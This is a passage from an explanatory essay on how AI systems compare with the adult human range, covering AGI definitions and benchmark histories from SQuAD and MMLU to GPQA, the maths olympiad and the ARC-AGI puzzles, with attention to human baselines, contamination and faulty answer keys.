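The pass marks suggest that many adults would score far below 100. Four points depend on Raven's matrices, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, and the half of the population below the median would get none of those points. The suggested standard for science, social science and history is the highest grade on US exams for advanced high-school students, which roughly a fifth of test-takers achieve. In algebra, geometry and probability, even the first point requires solving problems at the level of a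 college entrance exam.

Consider again the hypothetical woman with an IQ of 65 who works in a hotel laundry. She would probably lose:

- six points for science, social science and history;
- eight for mathematics beyond arithmetic;
- four for Raven's matrices;
- three for writing, where the standard is a good mark on an essay from a graduate admissions exam;
- six for producing ideas and words quickly, where each point requires the speed of a typical well-educated adult.

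That is 27 points before counting the harder reading, visual and reasoning tasks. But she could earn points for memory storage, where GPT-5 earned none. She remembers what her supervisor told her on Monday, who was at work yesterday and how last weekend's film ended. The tasks also include reciting a limerick and redrawing a circuit diagram after two days, which she might not be able to do.

Her total could easily be lower than GPT-5's, and the mean would then place GPT-5 above her. The stricter rules, the minimum and the geometric mean, might not place her any higher than GPT-5. Nearly every point for on-the-spot reasoning requires at least average performance or an accuracy close to that of educated people, so she could score zero in that area. Both rules would then give her 0, the same as GPT-5. A similar floor effect makes IQ tests uninformative at very low scores. To compare a system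 with the lower end of the adult range, the areas would need tasks that nearly all adults can do.

### A percentile for each ability

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a framework that compares systems directly with people and doesn't calculate a total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception;
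- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

For each faculty, examiners would give people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and report the percentage of people that each system outperforms. The tasks would be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method only with hypothetical systems, so they haven't yet shown where any real AI system ranks.

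They expect a system that is above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that standard. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system that met the standard would be much more evenly capable than the typical adult.

Burnell and colleagues propose a human sample representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They want to know how systems will cope with situations that require adult knowledge, which people usually develop through schooling. That is a sensible choice for defining AGI, but it excludes many of the people "village idiot level" refers to.

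Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 adults didn't finish secondary school, and a test samples only the other 800. A system that outperforms 40 of those 800 is at the 5th percentile of the sample. If it also outperforms 100 of the 200 without a diploma, it is at the 14th percentile of the whole town. A system could do worse than everyone in the sample and still outperform some adults. As with "Levels of AGI", which some of the same researchers wrote, the percentiles don't refer to all adults. Examiners could fix this by also testing people without a diploma and publishing both sets of percentiles.

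People who agree on all ten of a system's percentiles can still disagree about whether it has reached human level, depending on how they think general intelligence relates to particular abilities. For example, they might disagree about a hypothetical system that proves new theorems and explains them in fluent conversation, but starts each day knowing only what it knew when its developers finished training it.

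### The case that general intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) would probably call the theorem prover generally intelligent. In their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they assume that people have general intelligence and argue that it can't require every ability, since no person has them all. They also complain that after each success, sceptics retreat to predicting failure at whatever task is just beyond current systems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

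Chen and colleagues look for increasingly demanding kinds of evidence rather than one decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where three of the four authors work, describes three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have made. Chen and colleagues say leading language models have reached the first two tiers.

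A real case supports their view of the theorem prover. The American patient Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation, and his IQ remained above average. Few people would say the operation removed his general intelligence, so it would be inconsistent to deny that a machine has general intelligence only because it has the same deficit.

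The tiers are less convincing evidence about the lower end of the adult range. Machines, unlike most people, can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones, so a system could reach the expert tier without surpassing the least able adults at every task.

The *Nature* commentary also drew responses elsewhere, including the Leiter Reports post whose readers gave such contradictory answers. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects mainly to the question itself, but also criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters for the theorem prover, which may be generally intelligent in the way that Molaison was but isn't AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Their definition requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and the prover can't remember the previous day as such an adult can.

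### The case that one missing faculty disqualifies

The opposing view is that a system isn't at human level if it lacks any basic faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its worst component. Without lasting memory, the theorem prover can't learn a colleague's preferences, build on last week's failed proof or get better at its job, however skilled it is at mathematics. Molaison's case supports this view as well, since he needed care for the rest of his life despite his IQ.

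Taken literally, however, the rule would exclude many people. Suppose we required a score above the 2nd percentile in each of ten faculties, and scores in any two faculties had a correlation of 0.5. Only about 2 percent of adults would fail in any particular faculty, but about 13 percent would fail in at least one. Someone born deaf would score zero in auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they are below human level.

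Supporters can reply that only some faculties are essential. Deaf people can do nearly everything else, using means such as sign language and writing, whereas losing the ability to form memories affects almost every part of life. This is a good reason to care more about memory than hearing, but it replaces a simple rule with a judgment about which losses a person or machine can work around.

The theorem prover might be able to work around its poor memory by writing notes each evening and reading them each morning, as a forgetful person might use a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a system a long record of its past takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Krakauer, by contrast, argues that testing a model without its tools is like measuring a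 literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools.

It makes sense to judge what AI can do by testing the system people actually use. To check whether notes are an adequate substitute for memory, an examiner could give the theorem prover and a group of adults a month of connected tasks, let both keep notes, and compare how much each improves.

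### The case against a single ranking

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, co-written by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, rejects ranking systems like the theorem prover on a single line. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any way of reducing this ability to one number is arbitrary. It calls AI "strange" because AI combines abilities in patterns not seen in people. On this view, a system can make a foolish mistake and still have general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't show that it has abilities the test didn't measure.

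The theorem prover shows why the number is arbitrary. Suppose it scores 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory, while the woman in the laundry scores 1 and 7. It ranks above her only if mathematics gets more than about 44 percent of the weight. The right weight depends on the purpose, not on anything about either of them. A university looking for new proofs would give mathematics far more weight than a hotel looking for a reliable employee.

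We can still make some comparisons without placing every system on a single line. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every one of the ten areas of *A Definition of AGI*, so it comes out ahead or level whatever weights we choose. Similarly, a system has passed a person on every weighting only if it at least equals them in each area. By this standard, neither the theorem prover nor the woman in the laundry has passed the other, because she is better at remembering yesterday and it is better at proving theorems.

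## When systems passed people on language, knowledge and reasoning tests

Between 2018 and 2025, AI systems passed the published human score on most of the best-known written tests. The dates have to come from individual benchmarks that have both a human score and a series of machine scores, because a rule for combining abilities can't provide them.

The table below includes BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench, which has more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers at 132 institutions. It also includes the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Scores are percentages or index points out of 100, except for the IMO. The last column shows whether developers had trained the system on the benchmark's own examples.

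| Benchmark | Comparison group | Human score | System | Its score | Date | Trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exact match | Single crowdworkers | 82.3 | Microsoft's reading system | 82.7 | January 2018 | Yes |
| GLUE | Briefly trained crowdworkers | 87.1 | XLNet | 88.4 | By early July 2019 | Yes |
| SuperGLUE | Mostly panels of crowdworkers | 89.8 | DeBERTa | 89.9 | 29 December 2020 | Yes |
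| MMLU | Non-specialist crowdworkers | 34.5 | GPT-3 | 43.9 | Model May 2020, test September 2020 | No |
| MMLU | Estimated experts | 89.8 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0 | December 2023 | No |
| BIG-bench Hard | Average rater | 67.7 | Codex | 73.9 | October 2022 | No |
| BIG-bench Hard | Best rater on each task | 94.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just below | 93.1 | June 2024 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Experts with PhDs | Just under 70 | o1 | 77.3 | September 2024 | No |
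| IMO 2025 | Gold-medal line | 35 of 42 | Gemini Deep Think, level with it | 35 of 42 | July 2025 | Not on that year's problems |

### Systems trained for one benchmark

AI systems first passed people by a very narrow margin. eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Sets New Machine Reading Comprehension Record* (2018) reports that in January 2018 Microsoft's system matched SQuAD's answer key on 82.650 percent of questions. A system from Alibaba scored 82.440, and people scored 82.304. On a test of roughly 10,000 questions, Microsoft's lead over people comes to about 35 answers.

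SQuAD also has a looser measure called F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the answer key. People scored 91.2 on it, and systems passed them only later that year. *BERT* (2018) lists 91.7 for the best system on the December leaderboard and 93.2 for seven BERT models combined.

The Associated Press's *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018) describes how the Microsoft system named the wrong man when asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in a season. The passage gave the numbers, and the system only had to recognise that seven is more than four. In the same article, the computer scientist Michael Littman argued that nobody can really do better than people on SQuAD, because people decide what counts as correct. But the SQuAD score measures how well a system predicts which words people will highlight, and a system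 can do that better than one person can.

Whether BERT outscored humans on SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, depends on which human score is used. BERT scored 86.3 percent, above the 85 percent of a single human expert but below the 88 percent of five people's combined answers. Both human figures come from only 100 questions, so neither difference is reliable.

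*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well people did on GLUE after learning each task from short instructions and 20 examples. They averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system on 24 May 2019. Wang and colleagues report that XLNet had scored 88.4 by early July, passing the human average about six weeks after it was published. But systems were ahead on only four of the nine tasks. On a separate set of sentence pairs that tests the logic of language, the best systems scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80. On some kinds of reasoning, those systems did no better than chance.

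Sources disagree about whether Microsoft or Google first outscored people on SuperGLUE. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a single Microsoft model did so on 29 December 2020, scoring 89.9 against 89.8 for people. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, puts Google first, with a score of 90.2 on 5 January 2021, a day before a combination of DeBERTa models reached 90.3.

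*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that a model could beat the human average without beating people on every task. The single DeBERTa model scored below people on five of the eight tasks. It was about nine points ahead on MultiRC, the reading test with contradictory entries in its answer key, and without that task its average would have been below the human average. On COPA and the Winograd Schema Challenge, where people had perfect scores, DeBERTa scored 96.8 and 95.9.

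### The same tasks without special training

All these systems had gone through fine-tuning, in which developers continue a model's training on labelled examples from the benchmark itself. A general-purpose system takes the test with only instructions, or with a few worked examples in its prompt. The difference in scores can be very large:

| SuperGLUE task | People | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | DeBERTa, a few examples in the prompt | ChatGPT, instructions only |
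|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | 82.1 | 86.8 |
| COPA: likelier cause or effect | 100 | 96.8 | 90.4 | 58.0 |
| RTE: whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 | 62.2 | 85.2 |
| WiC: whether a word keeps its sense | 80.0 | 76.4 | 50.8 | 64.6 |

The third column of scores comes from *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), which gave DeBERTa examples but no further training. It averaged 69.6 across all eight tasks, more than 20 points below the fine-tuned version, and did no better than chance on WiC. GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many parameters, scored only about 71, according to a chart in the *DeBERTa* team's conference slides.

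In early 2023, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues collected scores for ChatGPT that were below the human baseline on all five tasks they list. Fine-tuned systems had passed the overall human average more than two years earlier. ChatGPT's score of 58 on COPA is suspiciously low, since guessing would give 50 and the much smaller DeBERTa scored 90 after seeing examples. The researchers' wording of the questions may be partly responsible. On the other four tasks, ChatGPT scored 2 to 15 points below people.

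A person can learn these tasks from a page of instructions, so the system that wasn't trained on them is the fairer comparison for judging whether AI has a general ability to understand language.

BIG-bench was designed for systems without task-specific training. In April 2022 Google reported that its PaLM model, given five examples per task, had a higher average than human raters over 58 BIG-bench tasks, though the average rater did better on 35 percent of them. Other Google researchers then collected the 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater and called them BIG-bench Hard. In October 2022, OpenAI's Codex passed the average rater on 17 of the 23 when its prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Without the reasoning steps it averaged 56.6, well below people.

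The best-rater score of 94.4 is the average of the highest human score on each task. Different people may have been best at different tasks, so perhaps no single person could match it. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its Gemini models, gives 83.6 for Gemini Ultra and 83.1 for GPT-4, both between the average-rater and best-rater scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was within about a point of the best-rater score in June 2024. By then the test had little room left to distinguish the strongest models.

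### MMLU: from non-specialists to experts

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The paper gives two human scores on the test, which can be used to measure how long AI took to get from the lower score to the higher one.

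The lower figure, 34.5 percent, is the score of crowdworkers with no special knowledge who took the test. Each question had four options, so random guessing would average 25 percent. If the crowdworkers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 13 percent of the answers.

The higher figure, 89.8 percent, is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores from the exams that supplied their questions, such as around 87 percent for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such scores, they made what they call "an educated guess". No group of experts sat the test, and the figure combines estimates for a different specialist in each subject.

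GPT-2 scored 32.4 after extra training on other question sets, just below the non-specialist crowdworkers. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, passed them both with five examples in its prompt (43.9) and with none (about 37.7). Its three smaller versions scored between 24.9 and 26.0, no better than guessing.

In December 2023, 43 months after GPT-3, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04 percent and was the first model above the expert estimate. For each question, Gemini wrote out its reasoning 32 times and gave the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise, it answered directly. The resulting score is comparable to a panel vote, while the expert estimate is for individuals. When tested with the method used for GPT-3, which was five examples and one direct answer, Gemini scored 83.7 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

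The interval is longer if we require a single attempt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported 88.0 for GPT-4o and 92.3 for o1-preview, with one answer per question. The interval is then at most 52 months, since another model may have passed 89.8 earlier in the year.

It could also be shorter, because errors in MMLU's answer key would lower a real expert's score. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49 percent of the questions are faulty. An expert who got 89.8 percent of the sound questions right but matched the key on only a quarter of the faulty ones would score 85.6 percent overall. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because an expert could still guess the expected answer to some faulty questions.

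AI took about three to four and a half years to move from GPT-3's level to estimated expert level on MMLU. Most of the uncertainty comes from how examiners set the expert score and how many attempts they allow the model.

### Faulty questions and contamination

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 were faulty, mostly because the answer key was wrong. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it. In one logic question, a formula is marked correct with a pair of brackets and incorrect without them, although the brackets don't change its meaning.

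Such faults can change which model appears to be better. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 57 percent on all 100 virology questions, ranking 16th, but 93 percent on the questions without errors, tying for first. Gemini's overall lead of 0.24 points over the expert estimate means very little on a test with this many errors.

The faulty questions may also reveal contamination. A system that knows the subject should usually disagree with a wrong answer key, so agreement suggests that it has memorised the key. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues treat as possible evidence of memorisation. The evidence is weaker in law, where a common fault is that the question omits the jurisdiction. A model that assumes US law could agree with the key without having seen it.

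An experiment by Google gives clearer evidence that a small amount of related text can inflate a score. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short description. Google trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages from which the benchmark's training questions came, and its score on separate questions rose to 96.0 percent. Google chose to report a score of 87.8 percent, measured after removing such material. The two scores come from prompts with different numbers of examples, so not all of the gap is due to contamination. People score 95.6 percent, so the extra training was enough to make the model appear to pass them.

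New questions are a good check for contamination. Google's team wrote a private programming test, and Gemini Ultra scored 74.9 percent on it, compared with 74.4 percent on HumanEval, a similar public test. If it had memorised the public answers, it should have done worse on the private test. Gemini Ultra also solved 32 percent of recent American competition problems, and GPT-4 solved 30 percent. Contamination makes it uncertain exactly when systems passed people, but it can't explain the whole rise in scores since GPT-3.

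### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. The claim became one of the best-known comparisons between AI and people. Eric Martínez re-examined it in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), keeping the reported score but changing the people with whom he compared it:

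| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th | Not stated |
| July test-takers | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The exam is held in February and July. Most law graduates take it in July, and many February takers have failed before, so a score that beats nine in ten February takers beats only about two in three July takers.

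Each row makes a different comparison. The people who passed are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers. GPT-4 would rank near the bottom of that group on essays, which are closest to a lawyer's written work. Martínez had to estimate some of the distributions, so the exact percentiles are uncertain, but the direction of the change is clear.

Even the lowest row compares GPT-4 with law graduates. Very few adults could pass a bar exam without legal training, so GPT-4's score would be close to the 100th percentile among all adults.

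### Graduate science and competitions

GPQA is a set of science questions that people with PhDs wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. According to OpenAI, when GPQA appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39 percent and experts scored 70 percent. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs in September 2024. They scored just under 70% on the Diamond set, according to a press report reposted by Human Progress, while o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question. Using new experts was sensible because the questions were chosen partly because the original checkers had answered them correctly, which would have inflated those checkers' score.

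Most of o1's lead over the experts' overall average came from physics, where it scored 92.8 percent, compared with 64.7 percent in chemistry and 69.2 percent in biology. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed o1 was better than a PhD at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable in every respect.

Competitions, like online games, rank everyone who takes part. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, GPT-4o placed at the 11th percentile, o1-preview at the 62nd and o1 at the 89th. GPT-4o's result is a rare example of a machine placing near the bottom of a ranking of real people. But like StarCraft players, the people in that ranking chose to compete, and even the weakest can write programs.

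The number of attempts matters in competitions too. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. When it generated 1,000 answers to each problem and another program chose between them, it scored 93 percent, which OpenAI said would place it among the top 500 students in the country. A version of o1 tuned for programming was at the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the usual 50 submissions per problem, and would have won gold with 10,000.

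Results at the mathematical olympiad show the move from specialised to general systems. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

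In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think read the olympiad problems in English, kept to the contest's time limit and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for students. This makes the olympiad result more trustworthy than a score from a company's own test. OpenAI also announced a score of 35 for an experimental model, but it had former medallists mark the answers. Google had given Gemini worked solutions and general advice on olympiad problems, which is more preparation than instructions alone, but human contestants prepare in much the same way.

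Each country enters at most six students. Of the 630 contestants, 67 won gold and five got full marks, so both systems were level with roughly the top tenth but below the very best.

### The position in late 2026

GPQA no longer separates the best systems. The testing company Vals AI has archived its leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, where the top scores were about 95 percent on 1 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, an independent set of test results, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.3 percent. The difference between those figures is two or three of the test's 198 questions. Epoch AI had called the benchmark saturated in May, along with many other tests of science, mathematics and programming whose answers are easy to mark.

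Harder tests often have no human score to pass. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. No single person could be expert in all of them, so a fair human baseline would need a different specialist for almost every group of questions. The exam's designers also rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low scores at its launch in 2025.

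FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, checked the test's answer key for chemistry and biology in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers. A system that scored close to 100 percent on those questions would have to give many of the same wrong answers as the key.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, also has no comparison group. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems as small research projects in their own fields. A Tier 4 score gives the share of problems a system can solve, but doesn't show how many mathematicians would have solved fewer.

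Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems can still test AI systems after they surpass experts, because it consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A computer program can check each proposed solution. Humans score zero by design, so a system that solves one problem has done better than everyone who has tried it. Epoch AI concedes that the results may not add up to a simple accuracy score, and treats each problem as a case study.

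Claims that AI has solved open problems need more checking than test scores. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was useful to mathematicians but was not a discovery.

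The January 2026 claim about Erdős problem 728 held up much better. GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously by AI. He added that people had needed to reconstruct what Erdős meant, and that the literature contained similar results with similar methods.

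Checking a proof in Lean shows that it establishes the statement as written. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and that nobody had solved it before. An informal proof also needs an expert to read it for errors, so a company's announcement alone is weak evidence of a new result.

### What high scores leave open

Most of these faults don't undermine the strongest results. When a system scores 95 percent on questions where specialists average 70, the gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error or a few wrong answers. Together with olympiad solutions that official judges marked, this shows that AI has reached or passed expert level on many self-contained academic problems.

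These questions are too hard to reveal much about the lower end of the adult range. Most adults would be guessing on GPQA, and someone who guesses could easily get anywhere from 40 to 60 of the 198 questions right. On MMLU, even the average crowdworker scored only 9.5 points above chance. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance, as many adults would, so the results don't show which of those models was more able.

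Of the benchmarks in the record, SuperGLUE has the questions closest to what nearly every adult can do. In one item from COPA, a SuperGLUE task, a person's body cast a shadow over the grass, and the test-taker must choose whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut. DeBERTa still scored below people on COPA when its average SuperGLUE score passed theirs.

Much stronger systems can still fail easy questions. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one school arithmetic problem from GSM8K. People get that problem wrong too, because its wording is misleading. Epoch AI's impression is that such failures are getting harder to find.

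## Results on tasks most adults find easy

Easy tasks are the best test of the lowest human-relative threshold. If 98 in 100 adults can do a task, a system that fails it every time ranks with the two who can't, so it has not passed the lower end of the adult range in that ability. If only ten in 100 can do the task, a system that fails it every time could rank anywhere among the other 90.

This reasoning works only if the system fails because it lacks the ability, not because of how examiners present the task. It also requires evidence that nearly every adult succeeds, and a test's name isn't evidence of that. For example, BabyVision is a set of 388 questions about pictures. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps AI models play games, reports that BabyVision's human scores come from 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. These graduates got only 89.5 percent right on the questions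 about connecting lines.

### Common-sense tests

Nearly every adult can solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. In "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the sofa. If we replace "wide" with "narrow", "it" means the door. The crowdworkers who set the human score on the SuperGLUE benchmark got all of its Winograd schemas right as a panel, while the fine-tuned DeBERTa model got six of 146 wrong in December 2020.

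The panel's majority vote hides individual mistakes, so those six errors don't show that DeBERTa performs worse than the least able adults. If five people each got six items wrong, independently of one another, there would still be about a 91 percent chance that their majority answers were all correct.

On HellaSwag, which tests whether a reader can choose a sensible continuation, people score 95.6 percent on average. BERT scored below 50 percent in 2019, partly because the designers chose wrong endings that models of the time mistook for right ones. OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4 in March 2023. Contamination can inflate HellaSwag scores, so it is uncertain when AI matched the human average. That average also doesn't show how weak readers do, and AI could have passed them years earlier.

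### ARC-AGI-1 and the spread among people

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker must apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, so a large vocabulary does not help.

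The designers first tested the private puzzles on two people, who solved 97 and 98 percent of them. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later tested more than 1,700 online workers aged 18 to 77 on the 800 public puzzles. Most received five puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit.

| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 783 | 946 |
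| Average score with one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average score with three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| People who solved every puzzle they tried | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| People who solved none | 8.6% | 16.7% |

If everyone had the same 64.2 percent chance of solving each evaluation puzzle, only 0.6 percent of people would fail all five. But 16.7 percent solved none, so people clearly differed in ability or effort. Some may have given up, since a quarter of the workers on this set stopped before the end. Five puzzles are also too few to measure one person well, because someone able to solve a fifth of the puzzles would fail all five about a third of the time. And the sample leaves out anyone who could not solve the practice puzzle.

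The best program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of simple operations. By 2024, a system built around GPT-4o, which wrote about 8,000 candidate programs, solved 42 percent of the evaluation puzzles with two attempts. This was well below the human average of 60.2 percent, also with two attempts, but the system probably did better than many of the people who solved nothing.

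LeGris and colleagues also show an evaluation puzzle that nearly everyone solved and the leading language-model systems did not. This failure counts against AI having passed the least able adults, but one puzzle is very little evidence. A better test could start with the 96 puzzles (74 training and 22 evaluation) that everyone who tried them solved.

AI passed the online workers' average in December 2024, though the comparison is approximate because the workers tried different puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88 percent at an estimated $20,000. The versions of o3 that OpenAI later released did worse, scoring 53 percent at the medium setting. The o3 that people could use in early 2025 was therefore probably still below the average worker.

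Later scores on this type of puzzle are harder to interpret. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reports testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers. The model's reasoning referred to the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The foundation concludes that the model's training included a lot of ARC material. Practice on very similar puzzles would reduce how much the model had to work out during the test, even if it had never seen the private answers.

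A model can also get the right answer using a different rule from the one people use. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises AI researchers for treating accuracy on abstract reasoning puzzles as a good measure of understanding.

### ARC-AGI-2 and "humans solve 100 percent"

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. In one puzzle, the test taker crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape. ARC Prize paid 407 people from varied occupations to try candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions.

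The human participants' average score depends on which puzzles are counted and how the results are grouped. Participants solved 62 percent of the puzzles they attempted, including some that ARC Prize later dropped. For the final set, Chollet and colleagues report 66 percent across all attempts and 75 percent when results are grouped by puzzle. Epoch AI gives an average of 60 percent.

In May 2025, the released version of o3 scored 3.0 percent. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5 percent as noise. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent. AI passed the average test taker during those 14 months, whichever average we use.

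ARC Prize also says that people can solve 100 percent of the puzzles. This means that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it, though not necessarily the same two each time. If only one adult in five can solve a certain puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 62 percent chance that at least two will succeed. On a benchmark made up entirely of such puzzles, each solved by at least two people, a typical person would score 20 percent, while humans as a group would score 100 percent.

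A system that scores 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2 is about level with one ordinary test taker, rather than 40 points behind. To measure the lower end of the adult range, the designers would need to keep only the puzzles that almost everyone solved.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short video games that nobody has seen before. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words or numbers, and they are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't matter.

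The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each completed level, it is roughly

(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the system's number of moves and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many moves gets 25 percent, and one that doesn't finish gets 0. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

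Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. People who got stuck on a level don't affect *h*, so an ordinary player can score far below 100 percent. For example, someone who matches the median on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40 percent. Someone who finishes every level but takes one and a half times the median number of moves on each scores 44 percent.

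The games also differ a lot in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all 10 participants completed one public game, while only six of 12 completed another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI benefits if the human score looks low, but ARC Prize has published 342 replays, so other researchers can check the estimate. The replays could also show how the weakest players did.

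A forum commenter, momom2, compares the "100 percent human-solvable" claim to p-hacking, which means analysing data in different ways until one gives the desired result, and says the scoring is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human. The first criticism is fair if readers take 100 percent to be a typical person's score, but the criticism of the scoring is exaggerated, at least since ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median.

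The scoring method can't explain the first AI results either. In the rescored figures for March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50 percent. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the median number of moves, so a completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4 percent. A system that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4 percent overall, so Opus 4.6 must have failed levels worth nearly all of the total weight.

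### Two scores for the same model

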